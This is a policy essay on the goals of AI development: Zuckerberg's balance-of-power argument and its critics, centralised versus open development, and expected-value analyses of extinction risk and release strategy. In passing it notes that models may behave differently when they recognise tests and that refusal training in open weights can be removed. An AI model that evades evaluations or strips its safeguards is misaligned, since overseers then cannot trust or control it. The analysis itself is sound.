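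The owner's influence can be subtle. In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg criticises laboratories that give models their own values, complaining that one leading model refused to help write to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. An agent could also influence its user without refusing anything, for instance by usually mentioning one airline first.

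In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power and with most of what he says about open models. But Masnick holds him more responsible than anyone else for turning an open web, where anyone could build, into a closed network, Facebook, which sued people who tried to build on top of it. Masnick also suspects that Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentration only when Meta fell behind in AI. That motive wouldn't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong, but Facebook's history is relevant to how Meta is likely to treat people who depend on it.

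Courts can punish a platform, though usually after the harm has occurred. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, Brandtzaeg (2026), a University of Oslo researcher who studies the social effects of AI, cites a case against Meta as a reason for public oversight. Shortly before the essay appeared, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $567 million towards repairing harms from its products, in addition to an earlier $375 million penalty in a child-safety case.

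He also thinks that people who turn to an agent for advice and comfort may need their neighbours and colleagues less. If so, a platform could weaken the loose social ties that people use to organise against powerful institutions, including the platform. The research he mentions links heavy chatbot use with loneliness, but this doesn't show that chatbot use causes loneliness, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

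Laws could make it easier for users to switch AI providers. For example, they could give users the right to export an agent's memory in a form that rival agents can read, much as people can keep their phone number when they change companies. This would help only if there were good rivals. Open weights would help more, at least for people with a computer that can run the model.

### Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument

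Zuckerberg regards wide distribution as the main protection against all these dangers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
2. If a few people, companies or governments hold superintelligence, or if it controls itself, everyone else will be worse off.
3. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check when none is far more powerful than the others.
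4. Giving everyone superintelligence would make their power equal enough for this to work.
5. Developers should therefore distribute superintelligence as widely as possible.

He illustrates it with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers than the other.

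The first premise is plausible, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. A single system might enforce a few rules that most people accept and leave them free to decide everything else, as a constitution does. Some people would object to that, as some would to a world of competing superintelligences.

The historical evidence for the third premise is mixed. Separate courts, parliaments and newspapers have restrained many governments. Windows on Theory credits the survival of American democracy more to such checks than to the wisdom of presidents. But Europe's great powers were fairly evenly matched in 1914 and still went to war. Balance tends to work better when the rivals also share rules and a way of settling disputes, and distributing AI doesn't create either.

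### The same lawyer with more computers

The fourth premise assumes that people with the same model have similar power. Zuckerberg contradicts this when he counts on the police and army to stay ahead of criminals by having more computing power. A rich litigant could outdo a poor one in the same way, by running thousands of copies of the AI lawyer to search every document and rehearse every argument.

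Economists often model contests with a formula that can show how much this matters. If two sides have equally good cases and one has *k* times as much computing power, its chance of winning is

*kʳ / (kʳ + 1)*

where *r* measures how much extra computing power helps. At *r* = 0 it makes no difference. The values in the table are only illustrations.

| How much extra computing helps | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
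|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*r* = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| A little (*r* = 0.1) | 56% | 61% |
| Moderately (*r* = 0.5) | 76% | 91% |
| In full proportion (*r* = 1) | 91% | 99% |

In court, *r* may be quite low. A case has a limited number of relevant facts and laws, so once both lawyers have found every good argument, more copies can add little. Zuckerberg could then be right that justice would become fairer. Trading, hacking and scientific research have no such obvious limit, so the lawyer example is probably one of the best for his argument and a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

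Meta's planned auction would decide who gets the extra computing power. Zuckerberg says it will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but Brandtzaeg objects that auctions allocate by purchasing power rather than need. A landlord might bid $1,000 to win an eviction case while the tenant, who has far more to lose, can bid only $20. Meta could reduce the problem by giving everyone a free allowance large enough for serious matters such as a court case or an illness. Zuckerberg promises free versions but doesn't specify how much computing power they will include.

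### Power among users and power over the system

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long supported decentralised AI, shares Zuckerberg's aim but thinks Zuckerberg's plan would give people access to AI without power over it. Shimabukuro reports his reply in a survey of the essay's critics, written with help from an AI model. Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among the users of a system from a balance of power over the system itself. If every agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, people have what he calls "home ownership in a company town".

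The distinction exposes a gap between the third and fourth premises. Suppose a billion people have equally good agents, so that none can dominate another. They all still depend on one company, which could make every agent a little worse at helping people criticise the company. The users' equality with one another wouldn't protect them from this, because it doesn't extend to the company.

Zuckerberg wants several laboratories with different values, open models that people can run elsewhere, and a private mode for agents. Each limits a different part of the owner's power. The private mode, for example, prevents Meta from reading a user's secrets but not from raising the price. Open models best address Goertzel's concern, provided they are nearly as good as the agents Meta keeps on its own servers. According to Axios, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer the day the essay came out and promised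 to release those of a version of its larger model, Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta is also giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg says that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. This is a real concession, but it covers only the safety of releases, not prices, privacy or how agents treat their users. He also acknowledges that he controls Meta, and directors who owe their seats to his votes may find it hard to overrule him.

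Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two researchers in Singapore, make a related objection, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. They doubt that a company can simply give "everyone" access. Using AI in South-East Asia depends on electricity, data centres, digital skills and chips, and American and Chinese restrictions affect who can buy the chips. Singapore has most of these, but some of its neighbours do not. A free AI agent would therefore do more for a Singaporean than for someone with an unreliable connection, and could widen the gap between them.

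Trajano and Luyt recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries as a matter of social and economic rights. They think Facebook itself gained most. United Nations investigators later documented its role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt argue that a platform that expands quickly with poor moderation can allow harm to grow, though they don't claim that the subsidy caused the violence there. If governments also came to rely on Meta for AI, the company could influence how countries use and regulate the technology.

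Their objection shows that the number of people with access is a bad measure of how widely power is spread. It doesn't show that South-East Asians would be better off without the agents, because a farmer who gets good medical advice from Meta has gained something, even if Meta has gained more.

### A single safety-minded project

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the dangers of AI and want one careful project to build the most capable systems. A commission of the United States Congress has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, which could also lead to a single project, though by agreement among companies.

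Centralisation has advantages. A project without rivals could delay a model for a year to study its flaws, since nobody else would release one first. It could combine the industry's chips and safety researchers, and it would have one set of weights to protect from thieves instead of five. These benefits matter most to people who think racing developers are likely to lose control of their systems.

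A single project would also combine several of the routes to concentrated power. Forethought warns that it would have little reason to share its best systems, because no competitor could take its customers. Armies and ministries would all depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect every system. Outsiders might be unable to check for hidden loyalties, because only the project's own AI would be good enough to find them, and that AI might have the same loyalty.

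They propose checks for any government that goes ahead anyway. Private companies would do some of the work, and several organisations would sell access to the finished models. Legislators and courts would oversee the project, preferably along with allied countries. Written rules would forbid using it for the political gain of any person or party, and no official could make major decisions alone.

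Whether these checks would work depends on what the overseers could do if the project ignored them. The atomic bomb is a discouraging example. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain sent scientists to the American project, but in 1948 the United States was still the only country with atomic weapons. Britain was in a weak position to insist on its veto, and gave it up that year.

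Overseers of an AI project would be in a stronger position if they kept control of something the project needed, such as some of its chips or its electricity. They would also need their own capable AI and enough staff to use it. METR had to rely on unreliable AI agents when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, even though OpenAI cooperated. A project that wanted to hide something would be much harder to inspect.

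The Windows on Theory essay, written after a discussion with Altman, rejects control by a government, a "safety conscious" laboratory or a well-meaning AI. It accepts that the risks are real but compares them with the Soviet spies of the 1950s and the terrorists whom American intelligence agencies pursued after 2001. Those threats were real too, it argues, but people later decided that giving up so much freedom had not been worth it. The essay also questions whether centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, since violent revolutions have often produced authoritarian governments.

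His comparison will not persuade someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, because no spy or terrorist of those years could have done that. But that person still has to explain why a project with no rivals would give up its power once the danger had passed. It would help if the project's authority expired unless several independent bodies renewed it, provided the project was not already strong enough to ignore them.

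### Publicly owned models

Public ownership offers another way to avoid dependence on a few companies. Brandtzaeg asks which kinds of AI should be public goods, and wants AI that strengthens schools, health services and local communities instead of serving only individuals. Like Zuckerberg, he rejects a single, centralised superintelligence, but he thinks people must also make some decisions together.

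In September 2025, for example, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training methods and code, and documented the training data so that others could inspect or reproduce the work. The data covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. Singapore's SEA-LION models, which Trajano and Luyt praise, focus on the languages and cultures of South-East Asia.

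A public model can restrain private companies even if most people never use it. If a company's agent is worth $50 a month to someone and a free public model is worth $35, that person will pay at most $15 for the company's agent, because above that price the public model is the better deal. The same applies to privacy and other terms. A school that can move to a public model doesn't have to accept a contract that gives a company its pupils' data.

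The protection weakens if the public model falls behind. If the company's agent becomes worth $500 a month while the public one stays at $35, the company can charge up to $465. Apertus was not among the most capable models when it was released, and keeping a public model near the frontier would cost a government billions of dollars. Several countries could share the cost, as European countries do for particle physics at CERN. For much routine work, though, a public model may not need to be near the frontier.

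Publishing a public model's weights also guards against government misuse, which public ownership alone can't do. If a ministry ran the only public model on its own servers, the government could read citizens' questions or make the model favour the ruling party. Once people have the weights of Apertus, no Swiss government can take them back or secretly change the copies. An open public model therefore protects well against both a dominant company and a later government that wants to misuse it. It offers much less protection against a small group with exclusive access to a far stronger system.

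## How to weigh benefits, catastrophe and power

Two people could agree on how likely AI is to cure cancer, kill everyone or entrench a dictator, and still want developers to pursue different goals. They may disagree about whether future people count, how much better it is to be very rich than comfortable, or whether anyone may put others at risk without asking them. Many of the arguments rely on comparing *expected values*, which are calculated by multiplying how good each outcome would be by its probability and adding up the results.

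### The cost of delay

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, has reached very different conclusions from two starting points. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from total utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much wellbeing as possible, including the wellbeing of people who would otherwise never exist. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling it would therefore mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

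Bostrom thinks that total utilitarians should put safety first, even though the argument above seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

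The argument applies most clearly to disasters that end all complex life, such as a huge asteroid impact. If AI systems killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own, a total utilitarian might think much less had been lost. That judgement would depend largely on whether the systems had any wellbeing.

On a *person-affecting* view, people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, but a patient who dies a year before a cure arrives has lost a great deal. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone with this view should care more about speed, and he has since tried to calculate how much more.

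### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence with having a dangerous operation for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence isn't safe either. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

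*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the forecast about ageing. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Suppose that waiting ten years to launch would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. A total utilitarian would wait, because cutting the risk by five percentage points is worth far more than the ten years lost. Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive would launch at once. On Bostrom's later assumptions, those people could expect about 1,260 more years of life if developers launched immediately and about 1,045 if they waited, because roughly 22% of them would die during the wait.

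Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best delay is

*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. It produces these delays:

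| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The delays are short because people also die during them. If the risk is 20%, a year of research that removed a tenth of that would lower the risk by two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

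Several changes to the assumptions affect the timing but not this pattern. People should wait longer if they care less about distant years, or if they value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries. They should usually launch sooner if life after superintelligence would also be much better. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, because researchers could then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before full deployment, often for a few months or years, and longer if tests keep going badly.

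In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in a note to the online version that the paper omits other important factors, including the interests of future generations, and that his models don't support any particular policy without further argument. The paper is therefore a poor justification for a developer racing ahead, but it shows that a person can accept a very high risk of extinction without being indifferent to human life.

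The acceptable level of risk may also depend on who is deciding. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more. An elderly chief executive who wants to live for centuries might therefore launch a system when a delay would be better for their grandchildren.

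### How much is extra wealth worth?

Many of the hoped-for benefits of AI are economic. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction those benefits could justify. He starts from estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

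A simple illustration uses the same number. Let being dead have a value of 0 and a present life a value of 6. A person should then accept a risk of death *d* if

*(1 − d) × value of the future life > 6*

The value of the future life depends on how much people gain from being richer. On a logarithmic curve it is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is future consumption as a multiple of today's. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so the value can grow without limit. On a curve that levels off, it is 6 + 1 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 7.

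| Rise in consumption | Value on the logarithmic curve | Highest acceptable risk | Value on the levelling curve | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| Tenfold | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| Thousandfold | 12.9 | 54% | just under 7 | 14% |

The two curves give similar results for a doubling but very different ones for a thousandfold rise. On the levelling curve, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 14%, because a person who already has a good house, good food and plenty of free time can buy little else that would improve their life.

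The curve also affects the choice between the two goals. Suppose that giving everyone fairly modest AI would double consumption, while the most capable system would multiply it by 1,000. On the levelling curve, the modest AI provides half of all the benefit that wealth could bring, so there is little reason to take risks for the rest. On the logarithmic curve, it provides only a tenth of the benefit of the thousandfold rise, so the capability goal looks much more attractive.

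Jones's full model gives lower limits because it assumes that people would get 2% richer each year even without AI. He considers AI that raises growth to 10% a year and AI that immediately makes consumption infinite. In some versions, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk that would be worth accepting in each case. The parameter *γ* measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines.

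| What AI brings | Nearly logarithmic (*γ* = 1.01) | Levelling (*γ* = 2) | Levelling faster (*γ* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and longer lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If extra wealth adds less and less value as people get richer, longer life matters far more than wealth. A tenth car adds less than the first, but in Jones's model each extra year of life is as good as the one before. So whether AI would slow ageing matters more than whether it would make people rich.

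These limits help in judging real estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. With *γ* = 2, a 10% risk is too high to accept for infinite wealth but acceptable for doubling everyone's life expectancy, so Hubinger's colleagues could accept his estimate and still disagree about whether to continue. However, his estimate covers AI in general, while Jones's limits apply to a single decision.

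In the model, caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the limit, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but not longer lives, the limit at *γ* = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. If AI also lengthens lives, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91% limit seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument, but Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could wait, make the technology safer and still get the longer lives, they would have no reason to accept a 91% risk.

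Jones points out another limitation of his model. It treats a disaster that is certain to kill 10% of people as no worse than a 10% chance of one that kills everyone, because an individual's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to remember the dead or carry on what they cared about. People who hold this view should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

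### Priority for the worst off

The risk worth accepting can vary widely between people. On the levelling curve in the illustration, someone with half of average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 26% for a tenfold rise, because their present life has a value of 5 instead of 6. Someone with ten times the average should accept only about 1%. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick should also generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait.

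Bostrom concludes that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, should favour shorter delays than others who care only about people now alive. One reply is that people over 70 have already had a full life, so society should protect the young from a gamble that mainly helps the old. He thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

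The argument for speed depends on the worst off receiving the benefits. If the person with half the average consumption had only a 50% chance of getting the tenfold rise, the highest risk worth accepting would fall from 26% to 15%. Amodei thinks the health benefits would reach the poorest countries quickly only with a huge effort. A prioritarian who doubts that anyone will make this effort has a good reason to prefer the broad-use goal. A developer that defends the capability goal by citing benefits to the poor should therefore have a credible plan for reaching them.

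### Consent and self-government

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping over an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström objects that the driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

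Patients can refuse a medical treatment, but giving everyone on Earth a veto over new technology would stop nearly all of it. Häggström therefore wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy.

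Bostrom's surgery comparison is weakest here, because the patient chooses the operation and nobody else dies if it fails. But people who would die of cancer during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. A defender of consent can answer that a company causes the risk from its own AI but doesn't cause cancer. That answer works well for a company deciding whether to launch, but less well for a government that bans a treatment some patients want, since the government is then preventing people from saving themselves.

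Voters would also have to decide how much risk is too much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Several competing developers could together make that many releases within a few years, even if each kept to a limit that seemed cautious.

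Developers who aim for broad use also need consent. A billion people may choose to use a model, but people who don't use it will also be exposed to any misuse. Wide adoption is evidence that people like a product, but it doesn't give developers permission to put non-users at risk.

Self-government can matter even if nobody dies. Suppose the most capable AI would make people ten times richer but leave all important decisions to a company or to the AI itself. If losing their say lowers the value of people's lives by 1, the highest acceptable risk on the logarithmic curve falls from 28% to 18%. On the levelling curve, the future would be worth 5.9, less than the present 6, so people should refuse the AI even if it is perfectly safe. Infinite wealth would only bring the value back to 6.

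Some people would object to weighing self-government against wealth. They think citizens have a right to make their own mistakes, even if a wise AI would govern better, just as an adult has a right to refuse good advice. For them, being richer doesn't make up for losing this right, so they would rule out some ways of pursuing either goal before comparing the benefits.

### Choices that people cannot undo

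A comparison of launching now with never launching leaves out the value of learning more. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being deadly, and success would raise the value of life from 6 to 8.3. Launching now has an expected value of about 6.6, so it seems better than never launching. But if a year of testing could show for certain whether the system was deadly, developers could launch it only if it was safe. The expected value would then be about 7.8, minus whatever is lost by waiting a year.

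Real tests are imperfect. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Poor tests reduce the value of waiting for results, but they also make it harder to know that the risk is low enough to launch. Before making an irreversible choice, developers therefore need a realistic estimate of what researchers could learn by waiting.

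Delay can have permanent effects too. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban, or that governments might keep the surveillance systems they build to enforce it. Development might also move to a less careful country. Aguirre's argument that people can build AGI later but may not be able to reverse a disaster is persuasive only if the pause leaves that choice open. A ruler who used AI to become impossible to remove would also close off future choices, even if everyone survived.

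### Utilitarians at AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that expected-value reasoning could itself become dangerous. He is mainly worried about utilitarians who give the wellbeing of AI systems the same weight as human wellbeing. If these systems could be happier and far more numerous than people, a future without humans might contain more wellbeing than one that kept them safe.

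Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names want human extinction. He thinks the danger would come from a conflict between goals. Suppose voters decided to keep humans in charge of society, and some employees at an AI company believed this would prevent an enormous amount of AI wellbeing. Those employees might release systems capable of taking control because they considered the risk of extinction worth taking.

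He calls the influence of such people an "insider threat" and profoundly undemocratic. His evidence that they have much influence is thin, since it includes friendships, marriages and past ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Such an estimate is much weaker evidence than a survey, and it doesn't show what those people would do.

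Participants in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* argued that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AI systems may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer. They added that an AI with the wrong goals would not necessarily make anyone happy, so even someone who hoped for a universe of happy machines would first need to solve the problem of control. One participant also complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because it has an unwelcome conclusion, when slave owners would have found impartiality unwelcome too.

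Hendrycks prefers *Eigenism*, which says people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. A participant replied that it gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. If that reading is correct, the theory is far from the common sense it is supposed to match. It also may not make people cautious, because a parent with a dying child could have a strong reason to gamble on a cure.

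Replacing utilitarianism would therefore not remove the danger Hendrycks describes. Bostrom's 2026 paper gives no weight to AI wellbeing, and its calculations still favour launching at high levels of risk. Hendrycks's complaint about democracy is more convincing, because any small group that risks other people's lives needs their permission, whether it hopes to benefit machines, patients or shareholders. But he also suggests that the American government might block utilitarian influence inside companies once AI can do more of the research. That would give officials power over which moral views may shape AI, and a later government could use the same power against its critics.

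### What the public wants

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, most Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and very few supported the current approach. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so a neutral pollster might have worded the question differently. Still, given the size of the gap, the poll doesn't suggest that most Americans have agreed to let developers race to build superintelligence.

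The result is less useful for choosing an acceptable risk. A person who wants scientists to agree first might accept a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for an end to ageing, or might refuse any chance of extinction. Pollsters could learn more by asking people which of several combinations of risk and benefit they would accept. They would also need to ask people outside the United States, who make up about 96% of those at risk.

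People may not want what Bostrom's model implies is best for them. An 85-year-old has a selfish reason to want superintelligence soon but may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom recognises this and adds that younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents.

The poll is compatible with support for the broad-use goal. OpenAI's huge number of users suggests that many people want AI that helps them, and they can want this without supporting superintelligence. But support for useful AI may have limits too, since the opinion piece in Mint describes Americans as increasingly sceptical about the benefits of AI and data centres.

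### The main positions compared

The table shows roughly how much weight each position gives to benefit, catastrophe and power. The last column is based on the assumption that the most capable systems would be more dangerous than those needed for most ordinary purposes.

| Position | Benefit | Catastrophe | Power | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total utilitarianism** (Bostrom's 2003 argument) | Very high, including benefits to people who may never exist | Decisive, because extinction loses the whole future | Important if it permanently reduces wellbeing | Capability eventually, with safety before speed |
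| **Concern for people now alive** (Bostrom's 2026 model) | Very high if AI greatly extends life | High, but set against deaths during a delay | Outside the calculation | Capability soon, often with a short pause before deployment |
| **Levelling value of wealth** (Jones) | Low for extra wealth, high for longer life | High | Outside the calculation | Broad use, unless capability would greatly extend life |
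| **Priority for the worst off** | Highest for the poor, the sick and the old | High, but lower for people with little to lose | Important because it affects who receives the benefits | Capability if the benefits would reach them, otherwise broad use |
| **Consent** (Häggström) | Not enough to justify imposing a serious risk | Very high | High, because the people at risk should decide | No dangerous new systems without democratic approval |
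| **Human survival and control** (Hendrycks) | High for humans, limited for AI systems | Decisive | High, because no small group should gamble for everyone | Capability only under human control |
| **Balance of power** (Zuckerberg) | High | High, but mainly as a result of concentrated power | Decisive | Both goals, with the strongest systems widely shared |

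## What each goal implies for release and access

After weighing benefits, catastrophe and power, a developer still has to decide who may use each model and on what terms. It can release a model in full, keep it secret, or choose something in between, such as letting people query the model without downloading it, or letting them download it without seeing its training data.

### From internal use to open weights

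*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. One level uses an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Level of release | Who can use the model | Who can inspect it | Who can modify it | Can the developer recall it? |
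|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully closed** | Some or all of the developer's staff | The same staff | The same staff | Yes |
| **Staged** | More people, or people with stronger versions, at each stage | Depends on the stage | Depends on the stage | Only until it publishes the weights |
| **Hosted** | Anyone the developer admits to its website or app | Outsiders see only the answers | The developer | Yes |
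| **API** | Programmers and the users of their products | Outsiders can test the answers systematically | The developer, and sometimes customers under its supervision | Yes |
| **Downloadable** | Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer | The same people, except for parts the developer withholds | The same people | No |
| **Fully open** | Anyone with a powerful enough computer | Anyone, including the training data and code | Anyone, and they can also repeat the training | No |

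A staged release gives a developer time between steps to look for problems. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while the company and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI planned to host Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

Developers can also restrict any of the middle levels to selected people. Solaiman considers this unreliable for downloadable models, because researchers share files with colleagues without the developer seeing it. A developer that wants to give different people different capabilities therefore has to keep the model on its own servers.

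More open releases make independent research easier and misuse harder to control. Among the language models Solaiman tracked, most with fewer than six billion parameters were released fairly openly, while large companies kept most of their more powerful models closed. Either caution or a wish to sell access could explain this pattern.

### Lending a tool without the blueprint

Computer scientists used to discuss release mainly as a question of what to publish. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that this leaves out a better option, because a model is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild it.

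Restricting the use of a model takes two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model or apply them through rules and vetting. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from changing or copying the model to escape the use controls.

OpenAI divided the uses of GPT-3, an early example, into three categories. Customers needed no special permission for some uses, such as extracting keywords from a text. They had to ask before using the model for others, such as social media posts, and OpenAI banned a third group, including spam. OpenAI could watch for violations, block the people responsible and change the rules later.

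Publishing only part of a system is a poor way to prevent harmful use. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model produced no text without that code, but users could find a replacement online and then had the whole system. Shevlane concludes that no amount of published information lets people use a system only for beneficial purposes.

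Shevlane also answers the objection that structured access gives developers too much power. Open release, he argues, lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. It may also help the powerful most. When handcuffs became widely available, the police gained the most because they had the legal right to make arrests. Similarly, employees can't install AI surveillance software to monitor their boss. Shevlane wants governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access, and suggests a shared organisation to host models for many developers.

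His reply shows that open weights don't guarantee a balance of power. The reply is less reassuring to people who distrust both the company and the government, because structured access doesn't let them take a copy of the model elsewhere.

### Why open weights are permanent

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people store copies on computers the developer doesn't control. It can delete its own copy, change the licence or sue people who break the terms, but it can't find and erase every other copy. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a year later, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

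Safeguards have a similar weakness. Some are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's servers, and people who run the model elsewhere can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but that training is stored in the weights, which anyone with a copy can change. In 2022 Shevlane described several attempts to make weights resist modification but called control over software on other people's computers "an uphill struggle". A developer should therefore judge an open release by what the model could do without safeguards.

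Published weights can't be recalled, which also protects honest users. Nobody can raise the price of a model they already have, or withdraw it during a political dispute. But a developer that publishes too early can't undo the mistake, while one that waits can still publish the weights later.

### What the four combinations recommend

Each combination of capability and access points to a different kind of release:

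- *A frontier model for selected users* belongs on the developer's servers, with vetting, records of use and a way to remove people who break the rules. The main question is who chooses the users.
- *Superintelligence for everyone* requires cheap hosted access, and open weights for people who don't want to depend on one company. It is safe only if the safeguards work for billions of users, or if society can cope when they fail.
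- *Specialised systems under licence* can be downloadable if misuse would do little damage. If a drug-discovery tool could also design toxins, its developer would do better to host it and check what people ask for.
- *Bounded tools for everyone* suit open weights, provided that the limits come from abilities the model lacks. If a model has the ability and merely refuses to use it, users may be able to undo the refusal.

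Developers with the same goal may release their models differently. One that pursues maximal capability may sell its best model widely to pay for the next one, or withhold it for safety or to prevent rivals from learning from its answers. One that pursues broad use can reach more people through a free website than by publishing weights that few of them could run, but people can't adapt a hosted model as freely.

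Release decisions often depend on the particular model. If free models can already be used to cause the same harm, withholding a new one prevents very little. If the new one could be used to cause much worse harm, the developer also needs to know how long its lead over other developers will last and whether defenders can use that time. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to make this judgement about hacking in 2026.

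### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised participants up to $100 million in free use, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

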